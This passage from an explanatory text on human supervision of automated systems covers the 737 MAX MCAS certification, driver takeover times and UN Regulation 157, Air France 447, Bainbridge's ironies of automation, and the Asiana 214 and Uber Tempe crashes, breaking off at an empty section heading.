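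The failure was noticeable, but the stick shaker warned of a stall that was not happening, and the disagreement alerts directed attention to the instruments. Only the turning trim wheel, the heavy column and the dropping nose pointed to the stabiliser. Even these signs did not look like an ordinary stabiliser runaway, because the movement stopped when the pilots trimmed and resumed after a pause. A supervisor needs signs that distinguish the fault from others and indicate the right action. More alarms can make those signs harder to pick out, particularly when one broken sensor feeds several systems and each raises its own alert.

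In its safety assessment, Boeing counted on pilots to re-trim promptly, among other responses. But according to the FAA, releasing the trim switch reset MCAS and allowed it to push the nose down again, so a crew that re-trimmed as expected gained only a few seconds of relief. Boeing's engineers had discussed repeated activations and judged them to be no worse than a single one.

Boeing intended every 737 MAX to display an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, less than 20 percent of the fleet. The House committee found that Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and did not plan to correct it until 2020. The alert would not have named MCAS, but it would have pointed to a sensor as the likely source of the crew's other alarms.

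The NTSB compared these accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. French investigators found that the succession of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly or connect it to the right procedure. The gap in the safety assessment had been known since at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design.

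The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX taking every possible alert into account, to require the same of manufacturers of other large aircraft, and to notify foreign regulators. It also called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for rules requiring those methods. The last two recommendations concerned diagnostic tools that would show pilots which action matters most when several alarms sound at once. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA said it would review all seven.

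The same reasoning applies to tests of any supervised system. Testers should introduce the original fault, such as a false sensor reading, and let it trigger every alarm it would trigger in service. They should also use ordinary supervisors who do not know what will happen. If testers reproduce only the dangerous symptom, the supervisors do not have to make the diagnosis they would have to make in service.

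### Whether the crews should have coped

Boeing told the House committee that its experts had expected crews to manage a faulty sensor with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". This view deserves to be taken seriously, because the cutout switches did stop MCAS and the first Lion Air crew landed safely. Pilots also had more information by the time of the second accident. In an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, the FAA had listed the signs of a faulty sensor, told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and stressed that the switches must stay in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Data from the Ethiopian aircraft suggest that the switches did not stay in that position.

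Critics countered that Boeing and the FAA had left pilots badly prepared. Boeing had asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA had agreed, so most crews first learned of the system after the Lion Air crash. Even the emergency directive did not name MCAS, because the FAA said an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency, when they needed to recognise a runaway stabiliser and act. Mica Endsley, a human factors expert and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that this lack of information had left pilots without an adequate understanding of what MCAS did. She also pointed out that the signs of an MCAS malfunction differed considerably from those of a runaway stabiliser, which would slow the diagnosis.

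Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the same committee that the startle effect of a sudden crisis "is real and it is huge". Indonesian investigators also found a physical obstacle in a simulator, where the control column became too heavy to move after two uncountered MCAS activations.

The critics have the stronger argument about certification. The first Lion Air crew's success shows that the fault was survivable, but they needed several activations to identify it and restored power to the trim motor once before leaving it off. To justify the major rating, nearly every crew would have had to succeed. If crews failed only once in 10,000 encounters, the chance of two failures in three encounters would be about 3 in 100 million. Other crews might have handled the fault without anyone reporting it, but it would take about 20,000 encounters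 to expect two failures. Mistakes by individual pilots may still have contributed. The NTSB acknowledged that training and experience affect how people respond, but noted that experts expect an aircraft's design to limit the consequences of human error.

The emergency directive also relied on the crew. After the first crash, the FAA kept the aircraft flying with a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. It formally assessed the risk in December 2018 and let the flights continue. An expert panel of the US National Academies later called for a substantial overhaul of the method behind that assessment, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA had declined to discuss the assessment itself with the panel.

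### What changed after the crashes

Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to activate only once for each episode of high angle of attack. It also limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, so that pilots could always control the aircraft with the column. The disagreement message now works on every 737 MAX, and Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures and proposed more training. By the time the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it had adopted the principle that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

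The FAA and Boeing applied this principle beyond MCAS. During the review they found an extremely remote computer failure that would also have required the pilots to respond in time. Boeing added a monitor that detects the resulting wrong commands and shuts them off. For the faults it covers, such a redesign is more dependable than a better estimate of human performance, because nobody has to guess what a startled crew will do.

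The US Congress also tried to improve the estimates. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 directed the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers to assess significant changes to an existing design using realistic pilot response times, and to give the agency the assumptions behind each assessment. The act also required manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience in their evaluations.

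Another section restricts the approval of new or amended airliner designs, but only after the FAA has issued regulations following an expert review. The FAA then cannot approve a design unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about response times, based on tests or analysis and on what human factors experts generally accept. The FAA (2021) summarised the section as a prohibition, but the condition appears in the text of the Act in GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a study by an aircraft manufacturers' association. The section sets no deadline for the regulations and lets the FAA decide which are necessary, so anyone relying on the prohibition would need to check that they exist.

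GAMA also examined where the four-second figure came from. FAA guidance for test flights allows at least one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and one to three more to begin the recovery. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the 737 MAX found that manufacturers seemed to assume the same times for airline pilots when designing aircraft. But a test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it. The panel found no studies that supported the figures, and research on airline pilots had measured much longer times even when the pilots expected the event. GAMA proposed that industry develop ways to validate assumptions about crews, including response times, with pilots who represent the eventual users.

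The company whose product is being tested can also improperly influence such tests. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reactions to an MCAS failure, which were part of the process for clearing the aircraft to return to service.

The FAA's 2024 guidance on hazard classes, described above, replaced a version from 1988. It implements Congress's instruction that manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. A manufacturer should now consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. If the crew cannot be expected to do what the assessment requires, it should change the task or the system. The FAA also lists sensors that feed several systems as possible sources of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards. An engineer who followed this advice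 would have had good reason to question the original MCAS.

The guidance is voluntary, however, and still lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly to a recognisable fault. When manufacturers check this assumption, they may also assume that the relevant alerts work, except those affected by the failure itself. On most of the 737 MAX fleet, one of the relevant alerts did not work.

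Work on better methods has continued outside the regulations. The FAA (2022) reported a special committee's advice that manufacturers share their assumptions about crews with airlines and check them against the airlines' experience. An airline could then tell the manufacturer if its pilots respond more slowly than the assessment assumed. In December 2024 the manufacturers' association, GAMA, followed its earlier study with *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis*, which it submitted to regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil.

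In June 2026 the FAA proposed a broad update of its certification standards for large aircraft. It described the proposal as deregulatory and aimed to lower costs and reduce the need for exemptions and special conditions. NATA's *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026), a notice from an aviation trade association, highlights changes to cabin interiors, evacuation and security. The proposal's aims are separate from the NTSB's 2019 request for validated ways to test what manufacturers assume about pilots.

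## Giving the supervisor enough time to take over

A supervisor who could handle a failure still needs time to do it. Takeover time is the time from a takeover request or failure until the person has resumed control. The time budget is the time from that same moment until harm would occur if nobody acted. Takeover time has to be shorter than the time budget by enough to allow for any braking or steering the situation requires.

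### From the alarm to steady control

Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway detects a closed lane ahead and sounds an alarm while the person in the driver's seat is answering email on a phone. The person has to notice the alarm, look up at the road, and understand that the cones close their own lane and that a lorry is coming up in the next one. They have to decide whether to brake or change lanes, then put the phone down and get their hands and feet to the controls. They also have to stabilise the car, because their first attempt at braking or steering rarely does so.

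These stages overlap, and people may act before they fully understand the situation. *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurers' accident research body UDV, gives how long 90 percent of drivers took to complete each step after a very distracting drive. They looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet in place within 6 to 7, and switched off the automation within 7 to 8. They took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and the speedometer, which UDV treated as signs that they were aware of the driving situation. Some of them probably drove for several seconds without knowing what was behind them.

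Most experiments measure takeover time only up to the driver's first deliberate input, often defined as turning the steering wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. The period after that can matter more. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured it separately for 30 drivers in a simulator. Visibility, the gap to the car ahead and that car's acceleration did not significantly affect the drivers' reaction time, which averaged 3.12 seconds. The gap and the acceleration did affect how long drivers then needed to get their own car under control, and the study linked shorter control times to lower risk.

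People may also drive worse than usual for a while after taking over. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, reports that drivers in simulator studies responded later and made more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres, and that these effects seem to get worse the longer the automation has been driving.

### What 129 driving studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The experiments gave 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. The researchers compared conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across studies, and then fitted a statistical model that combined both approaches.

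The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. Individual drivers must have varied more widely, since each figure is an average. The drivers with the longest mean time had received a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry, so their time does not indicate slow reflexes.

| Comparison within the same study | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
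| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Looking at a hands-free task instead of doing no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Receiving a request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | 1.41 seconds faster (five or fewer studies) |

Drivers who had more time to take over generally took longer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to motivation, since a driver who isn't in a hurry can check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. A low average takeover time is a poor target for designers, because a long takeover can reflect care and a short one may mean that the driver had to swerve.

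Handheld devices slow people down largely because it takes time to move the arms back to the controls. In related experiments, this movement took longer than perceiving and thinking about the request to take over. The type of warning matters mainly because people who are reading can miss a light on the dashboard. Age had no consistent effect.

The published averages may be misleading because of the effect of practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of them had already taken over at least once that day. The owner of a reliable car might get an unexpected request to take over once a year, and would be closer to a first-timer each time.

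Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how large a time budget is safe. They measured how soon drivers acted, and some experiments found responses that were fast but hazardous. The averages are also too low because they leave out drivers who never responded. And people in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so they may not react as they would on a road.

### Distance at 130 km/h

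At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres every second. The table shows how far it would travel at that speed over several intervals after a takeover request.

| Point after the request | Seconds | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean takeover time in Zhang and colleagues | 2.72 | 98 metres |
| 90 percent of distracted drivers have switched off the automation (UDV) | 8 | 289 metres |
| Automatic stop may begin under UN Regulation 157 | 10 | 361 metres |
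| 90 percent have checked mirror and speedometer (UDV) | 15 | 542 metres |

If a car could detect a blocked lane from only 150 metres away, the average driver would take over with about 50 metres left, which is not enough to stop. A slow but otherwise ordinary driver would need to start nearly 300 metres away.

Average takeover times can mislead. In one hypothetical group of 100 drivers, everyone takes over in 3 seconds. In another, 95 take 2 seconds and five take 15. The second group has the lower mean, at 2.65 seconds, but if drivers have 8 seconds to take over, five people in that group crash, while everyone in the first group succeeds.

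Real takeover times are skewed in the same direction. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that a substantial share of drivers need much longer than the average. The mean still gives some indication of the spread, since the two rose together across the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled (a correlation of 0.82). But it cannot show the rarest cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and even a one-in-a-million delay will occur in a large fleet.

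### The ten seconds in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives a driver ten seconds to take over before the car may begin to stop itself. The system must keep driving during that time, so the ten seconds are not the time left before the car reaches an obstacle. It must also step up the warning within four seconds and shut down any film or email on the car's own screens. It cannot switch off a phone in the driver's hand, which is the distraction that slowed drivers most in the experiments.

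Before a motorway exit or another event it knows about, the car must also request a takeover early enough that it could still stop beforehand if the driver did nothing. For roadworks or bad weather it did not know about, it must make the request as soon as it detects them. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve on its own. After a severe failure it may begin to stop immediately, so the driver cannot count on having ten seconds to take over.

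Ten seconds is well above the mean, and about two seconds more than it took for 90 percent of UDV's distracted drivers to switch off the automation. But those drivers needed 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and the speedometer. A driver could therefore meet the deadline and take control of a car at motorway speed without knowing whether the next lane was free.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movement. These signs may be up to 30 seconds old. The car must then warn an unresponsive driver and issue the takeover request within 15 seconds. In the slowest case the rule permits, the car would begin to stop 55 seconds after the driver fell asleep, having travelled about two kilometres. This delay is acceptable only if the system can still drive properly during that time.

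Researchers have not agreed on a better figure. The studies in Liang and colleagues' table recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the speed, the scenario and what the researchers wanted to optimise. On average, the recommended budget exceeded the takeover time by about 6 seconds, which is more than double the takeover time. The results in Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza's *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* also support asking earlier. But if the request comes much too early, drivers may see no reason for it and dismiss it as a false alarm.

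Liang and colleagues suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and then add a buffer. This would help a slow driver without annoying a quick one. But the prediction would have to be right for unusually slow drivers, and the review describes tracking drivers' gaze and mental state for this purpose as still emerging.

### Real roads and failures without warning

Takeover times measured in real cars vary widely. Liang and colleagues analyzed 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the pooled experiments. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a test-track study in which ordinary drivers needed an average of 5.1 seconds just to get their hands on the wheel after a clear request. Four of the 49 participants never tried to take over.

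In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023), thirty people on public roads each received four requests to take over, after five or six minutes of automated driving. They were already looking at the road for 38 percent of the requests, which should have saved them some time. People may look up less often once they are used to the car or have been watching a film for an hour.

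All these measurements depend on the car detecting that the driver needs to take over. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* uses the term "silent failure" for a failure in which the car gives no alert. The time budget starts at the failure, but the driver may not notice anything until most of it has gone.

DEKRA, a German vehicle-testing company, studied this with the Technical University of Dresden. Participants believed the car was driving itself, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was secretly steering it with a joystick. They read or worked on email, as a Level 3 system would allow. After several uneventful laps, they received a takeover request, either a false alarm or one with a reason. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning.

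None of the participants took over both in time and safely. Six reacted slightly late and barely kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. Most did not recognise the gradual drift as dangerous, even though the earlier alarm had led people to spend more time watching the road and the controls (about 44 percent of the time, up from 35), which should have made taking over easier.

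The participants had done nothing wrong. A human cannot serve as the fallback for a failure this hard to notice. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues heard a similar concern from eight professional driving assessors, who thought aloud while supervising a simulated Level 3 system in real traffic jams. The assessors said they needed continuous awareness of the traffic to trust the system and to act, and that awareness would be hard to maintain while reading a book.

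Level 2 systems can also fail without warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a crash in October 2022 in which a car steered itself onto a curved motorway exit without slowing down. The assistance then switched off without a warning, and the driver reacted only just before the car hit the guardrail. When the researchers tested two Level 2 cars on sharp curves and against stationary obstacles on a closed track, neither car ever prompted the driver to take over.

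### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more than four minutes to respond after their autopilot disconnected, but the aircraft still crashed into the Atlantic. The fullest account is the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

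The airspeed readings stopped matching, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection.

| Time since disconnection (min:sec) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | An alarm sounds, and one co-pilot takes manual control and pulls the nose up |
| 0:11 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
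| 0:31 | The airspeed display on the left becomes valid again |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1:37 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4:23 | The recordings end |

The crew noticed and acted almost at once, but the alarm indicated only that the autopilot had disconnected. The central display showed no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which BEA thought could lead pilots to fear flying too fast. Another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The co-pilots realised that something was wrong with their airspeed, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. They had practised it in a simulator, but never at high altitude, and without the many messages they now faced.

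The co-pilot's nose-up inputs, which BEA called abrupt and excessive, made the aircraft climb to about 38,000 feet. It lost speed as it climbed, then stalled. To recover, he needed to lower the nose, but he mostly kept pulling it up. The stall warning also became misleading. The aircraft's computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the co-pilot did push the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again, as if lowering the nose were a mistake.

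The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the plane was stalling. The captain returned nearly three minutes before the crash, which killed everyone on board. He had missed the start of the emergency, and the co-pilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything.

The sequence lasted almost 100 times as long as the average takeover in the driving experiments. The crew had much less time than that to recover, because their own inputs took the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly normally, in less than a minute. BEA judged that by about two minutes in, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered. The original fault was temporary, and all the airspeed displays were correct again about a minute after the disconnection. If the pilots had held a steady pitch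 and thrust, they would probably have had plenty of time to work out the rest of the problem.

Other crews had also commonly failed to diagnose this problem. BEA studied earlier incidents in which crews lost their airspeed readings in cruise and found that none had applied the emergency manoeuvre for it. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. Those flights did not crash, so the handling of flight 447 clearly mattered as well. Like Boeing's assessment of MCAS, the safety assessment had rated the loss of airspeed as "major" on the assumption that pilots would diagnose it quickly.

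The accident is a reason for anyone setting a time budget to consider what the supervisor will know at each moment and whether their manual skills will still be fresh, as well as how many seconds they will have.

### When an aircraft gives its crew less time

The crew of a cruising airliner usually has more time to take over than the driver of a car because there is little nearby to hit. Controllers keep other aircraft well away and the ground is several miles below, so the crew can often hold the aircraft steady while they read a checklist. A car in a 3.6-metre motorway lane has less than a metre to spare on either side, and there may be stationary traffic a few hundred metres ahead.

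Pilots have much of this extra time because the aircraft is high up. Flight 447 was descending at nearly 11,000 feet a minute when the recordings ended. At that rate, an aircraft takes a little over three minutes to fall from 35,000 feet, but less than six seconds to fall from 1,000. A failure just after take-off or just before landing, such as a "fail-passive" autopilot disconnecting, can therefore leave the pilots with no more time than a driver has.

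Cruising at high altitude does not always give the crew more time either. Flight 447 was near the upper limit of its flight envelope, where a clumsy control input can quickly use up the margin. A crew can also lose time before noticing anything wrong, as happened with the steeply banked airliner in 1991. And a pilot who is resting when the alarm sounds has to wake up fully before they can help.

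## Keeping the supervisor attentive, informed and in practice

Having enough time to take over helps supervisors only if they are watching, know what the machine is doing, and can still do the job by hand. Reliable automation tends to weaken all three, because it gives supervisors little to watch and few chances to practise.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators watch over a continuous industrial process, and took some examples from the flight deck. She starts from designers who think operators are unreliable and try to remove them by automating what they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to monitor the automatic system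 and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make a few well-timed adjustments and it settles smoothly, whereas beginners overshoot and then overcorrect. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. They will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Because people usually take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill than usual.

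Taking over also requires knowledge, which people retain by using it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build, so a supervisor who has to take over in a hurry starts without one. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

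Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring. She cited wartime research by Norman Mackworth to claim that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, even an attentive operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

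Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get little practice on the job. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically rather than relying on a human to take over. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

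### Watching for something that rarely happens

Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed targets. In his best-known experiment, volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour, about 26 percent in the second, and only slightly more after that.

That is a real loss, but milder than Bainbridge's wording suggests, since the volunteers still caught roughly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. However, Mackworth's volunteers had something to detect every few minutes, while the driver of a reliable car may wait months for a dangerous error and has no experimenter in the next room.

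Automation complacency is the tendency of people to check a system less once they have come to expect it to work. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with a simple flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. When they had only the gauges to watch, they did well in both conditions.

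A supervisor can become complacent without being lazy, because a person with several things to do will sensibly attend to the ones that seem to need it, and a consistent machine seems to need very little attention. In a car, the competing task may be having a conversation or using a phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, and research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rarer.

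This can cancel much of the benefit of a better machine. If a system fails *f* times per million trips and its supervisor catches a share *c* of the failures, the number that get through is:

*f* × (1 − *c*)

The figures below are invented.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million trips | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share the supervisor catches | 90% | 50% |
| Failures nobody catches | 100 | 50 |

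The new system fails ten times less often, but uncaught failures only halve, from 100 to 50. If the supervisor had gone on catching 90 percent, only 10 would have got through. If the supervisor had caught 99 percent of the old system's failures, only 10 of those would have got through, so the switch would make uncaught failures five times as common. The gain disappears if the share of failures that the supervisor misses grows as fast as the failure rate falls. A designer therefore has to measure the catch rate again after every large improvement in the machine.

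### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested Bainbridge's prediction about skills. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They graded the flying and asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. Sixteen people are too few to settle the matter, and the link does not prove that mind-wandering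 caused the worse performance. But the results suggest that hand-flying practice alone would not exercise the skills that had faded most.

Manual flying skills can fail too, as the abrupt control inputs on Air France 447 showed. The simulator pilots also knew someone was testing them, so they were probably more alert than a crew in the seventh hour of a quiet flight.

### Losing track of the mode

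A supervisor can be attentive and skilled and still be wrong about what the machine is doing. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a 1993 report for NASA by Sarter and Woods, collects cases of this from pilots' own accounts and from observations of crews in training. The cases are organised around three questions that pilots commonly asked about their automation, as recorded by an earlier researcher: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next?

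Sarter and Woods traced much of the pilots' confusion to weak feedback. The information was usually somewhere in the cockpit, but pilots had to find it on several displays and combine it themselves. Some modes also changed without a command from the crew. Confusion also commonly came from an incomplete understanding of how the modes worked and affected one another. Pilots coped by sticking to a few familiar methods, so they seldom discovered what they did not know. They had the most difficulty moving between levels of automation, which they did mainly during climb and descent, when they were already busy.

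The researchers then gave 20 experienced pilots a simulated flight with tasks based on these problems. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but the flight exposed gaps in their knowledge that could matter in an unusual situation with little time. Routine flights would not have revealed these gaps, because the pilots would have completed them without trouble.

### Asiana 214

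On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying the plane was experienced but still training on the 777, and beside him sat an instructor whose job was to monitor the flight. The weather was clear, and they were approaching visually, without the radio beam that normally marks the descent path.

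The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* reports that the aircraft was too high, and the pilot tried to descend faster by selecting a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots, one of whom was observing, noticed the change.

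At 500 feet, the airspeed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, but the engines were idling and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the approach, but they continued. At about 200 feet, they noticed that they were too slow and below the correct path. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, an investigator's presentation, records that the instructor called out "speed" and added thrust at about 90 feet and 110 knots. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

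The pilot flying told investigators that he had thought the autothrottle was "always working", even in hold, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). This was reasonable, because in other modes the 777's autothrottle can "wake up" and add thrust when the speed falls too low. It does not do so in hold, and pilots had to remember that exception. The NTSB investigator Roger Cox explained that hold mode made temporary thrust changes easier, because pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle first.

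The autothrottle does return to controlling speed if the autopilot is off and both pilots' flight directors (the guidance cues on their displays) are off at the same moment. Some crews briefly switched both flight directors off on certain approaches as an informal practice. On flight 214, a small difference in the order of the two switches meant that the two were never off together, so the autothrottle did not resume controlling speed. The 777's operating and training manuals did not mention the practice, so none of the pilots realised they had lost that protection.

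Two of the pilot's classmates said that an instructor had specifically warned their class about hold mode, which counts against the pilot. But an FAA test pilot who flew the Boeing 787, which has a similar system, told investigators that he had not understood the feature either, FlightGlobal reported. The head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that it was widely known.

The NTSB listed the crew's handling of the descent and their failure to monitor airspeed first among the causes. It named fatigue, the complexity of the automation, Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training as contributing factors. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The pilot had never flown such an approach outside a simulator, so he had to perform an unpractised manual task while supervising a system he misunderstood. Either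 problem alone might not have caused the crash, since a practised pilot would probably have noticed the falling airspeed whatever the autothrottle was doing.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated car that Uber was testing in Tempe, near Phoenix, struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph. A paid operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if needed.

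| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected her | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she is stationary or moving along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
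| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; begins a one-second delay before braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors had therefore detected the woman in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered such pedestrians and their training covered this.

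Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. During that second, the car was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave the operator no alert. If, after the delay, the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. The design left the worst emergencies to the operator, and in this crash the alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

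The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. NTSB investigators found that the operator had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. They calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and probably could have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The car would have stopped in time if the operator had braked hard within 1.9 seconds of it leaving a bend, which is little time to react without a warning. Braking later would still have lowered the impact speed.

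Uber had removed other protections. The car, a Volvo, came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because of possible radar interference and conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. A new tablet had made it easier to record events, and single operators allowed the company to run more cars.

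Each car had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. People tend to stop watching after that much repetition.

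The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a human factors website, called this surprising, since the NTSB had accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation. The criticism is partly fair. A company that employs hundreds of people to watch a machine should expect some of them to stop watching, and Uber had evidence that they did. But the operator had put the phone in place before setting off and watched a show for 40 minutes, which differs from a lapse of attention. For a designer, how the NTSB ranked the causes matters less than the fact that every remaining safeguard depended on one person's attention.

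Uber later restored the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking. Uber also removed the braking delay, made the software retain an object's path after reclassifying it, and installed cameras that alert operators in real time if they look away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

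### Warnings, cameras, practice and displays

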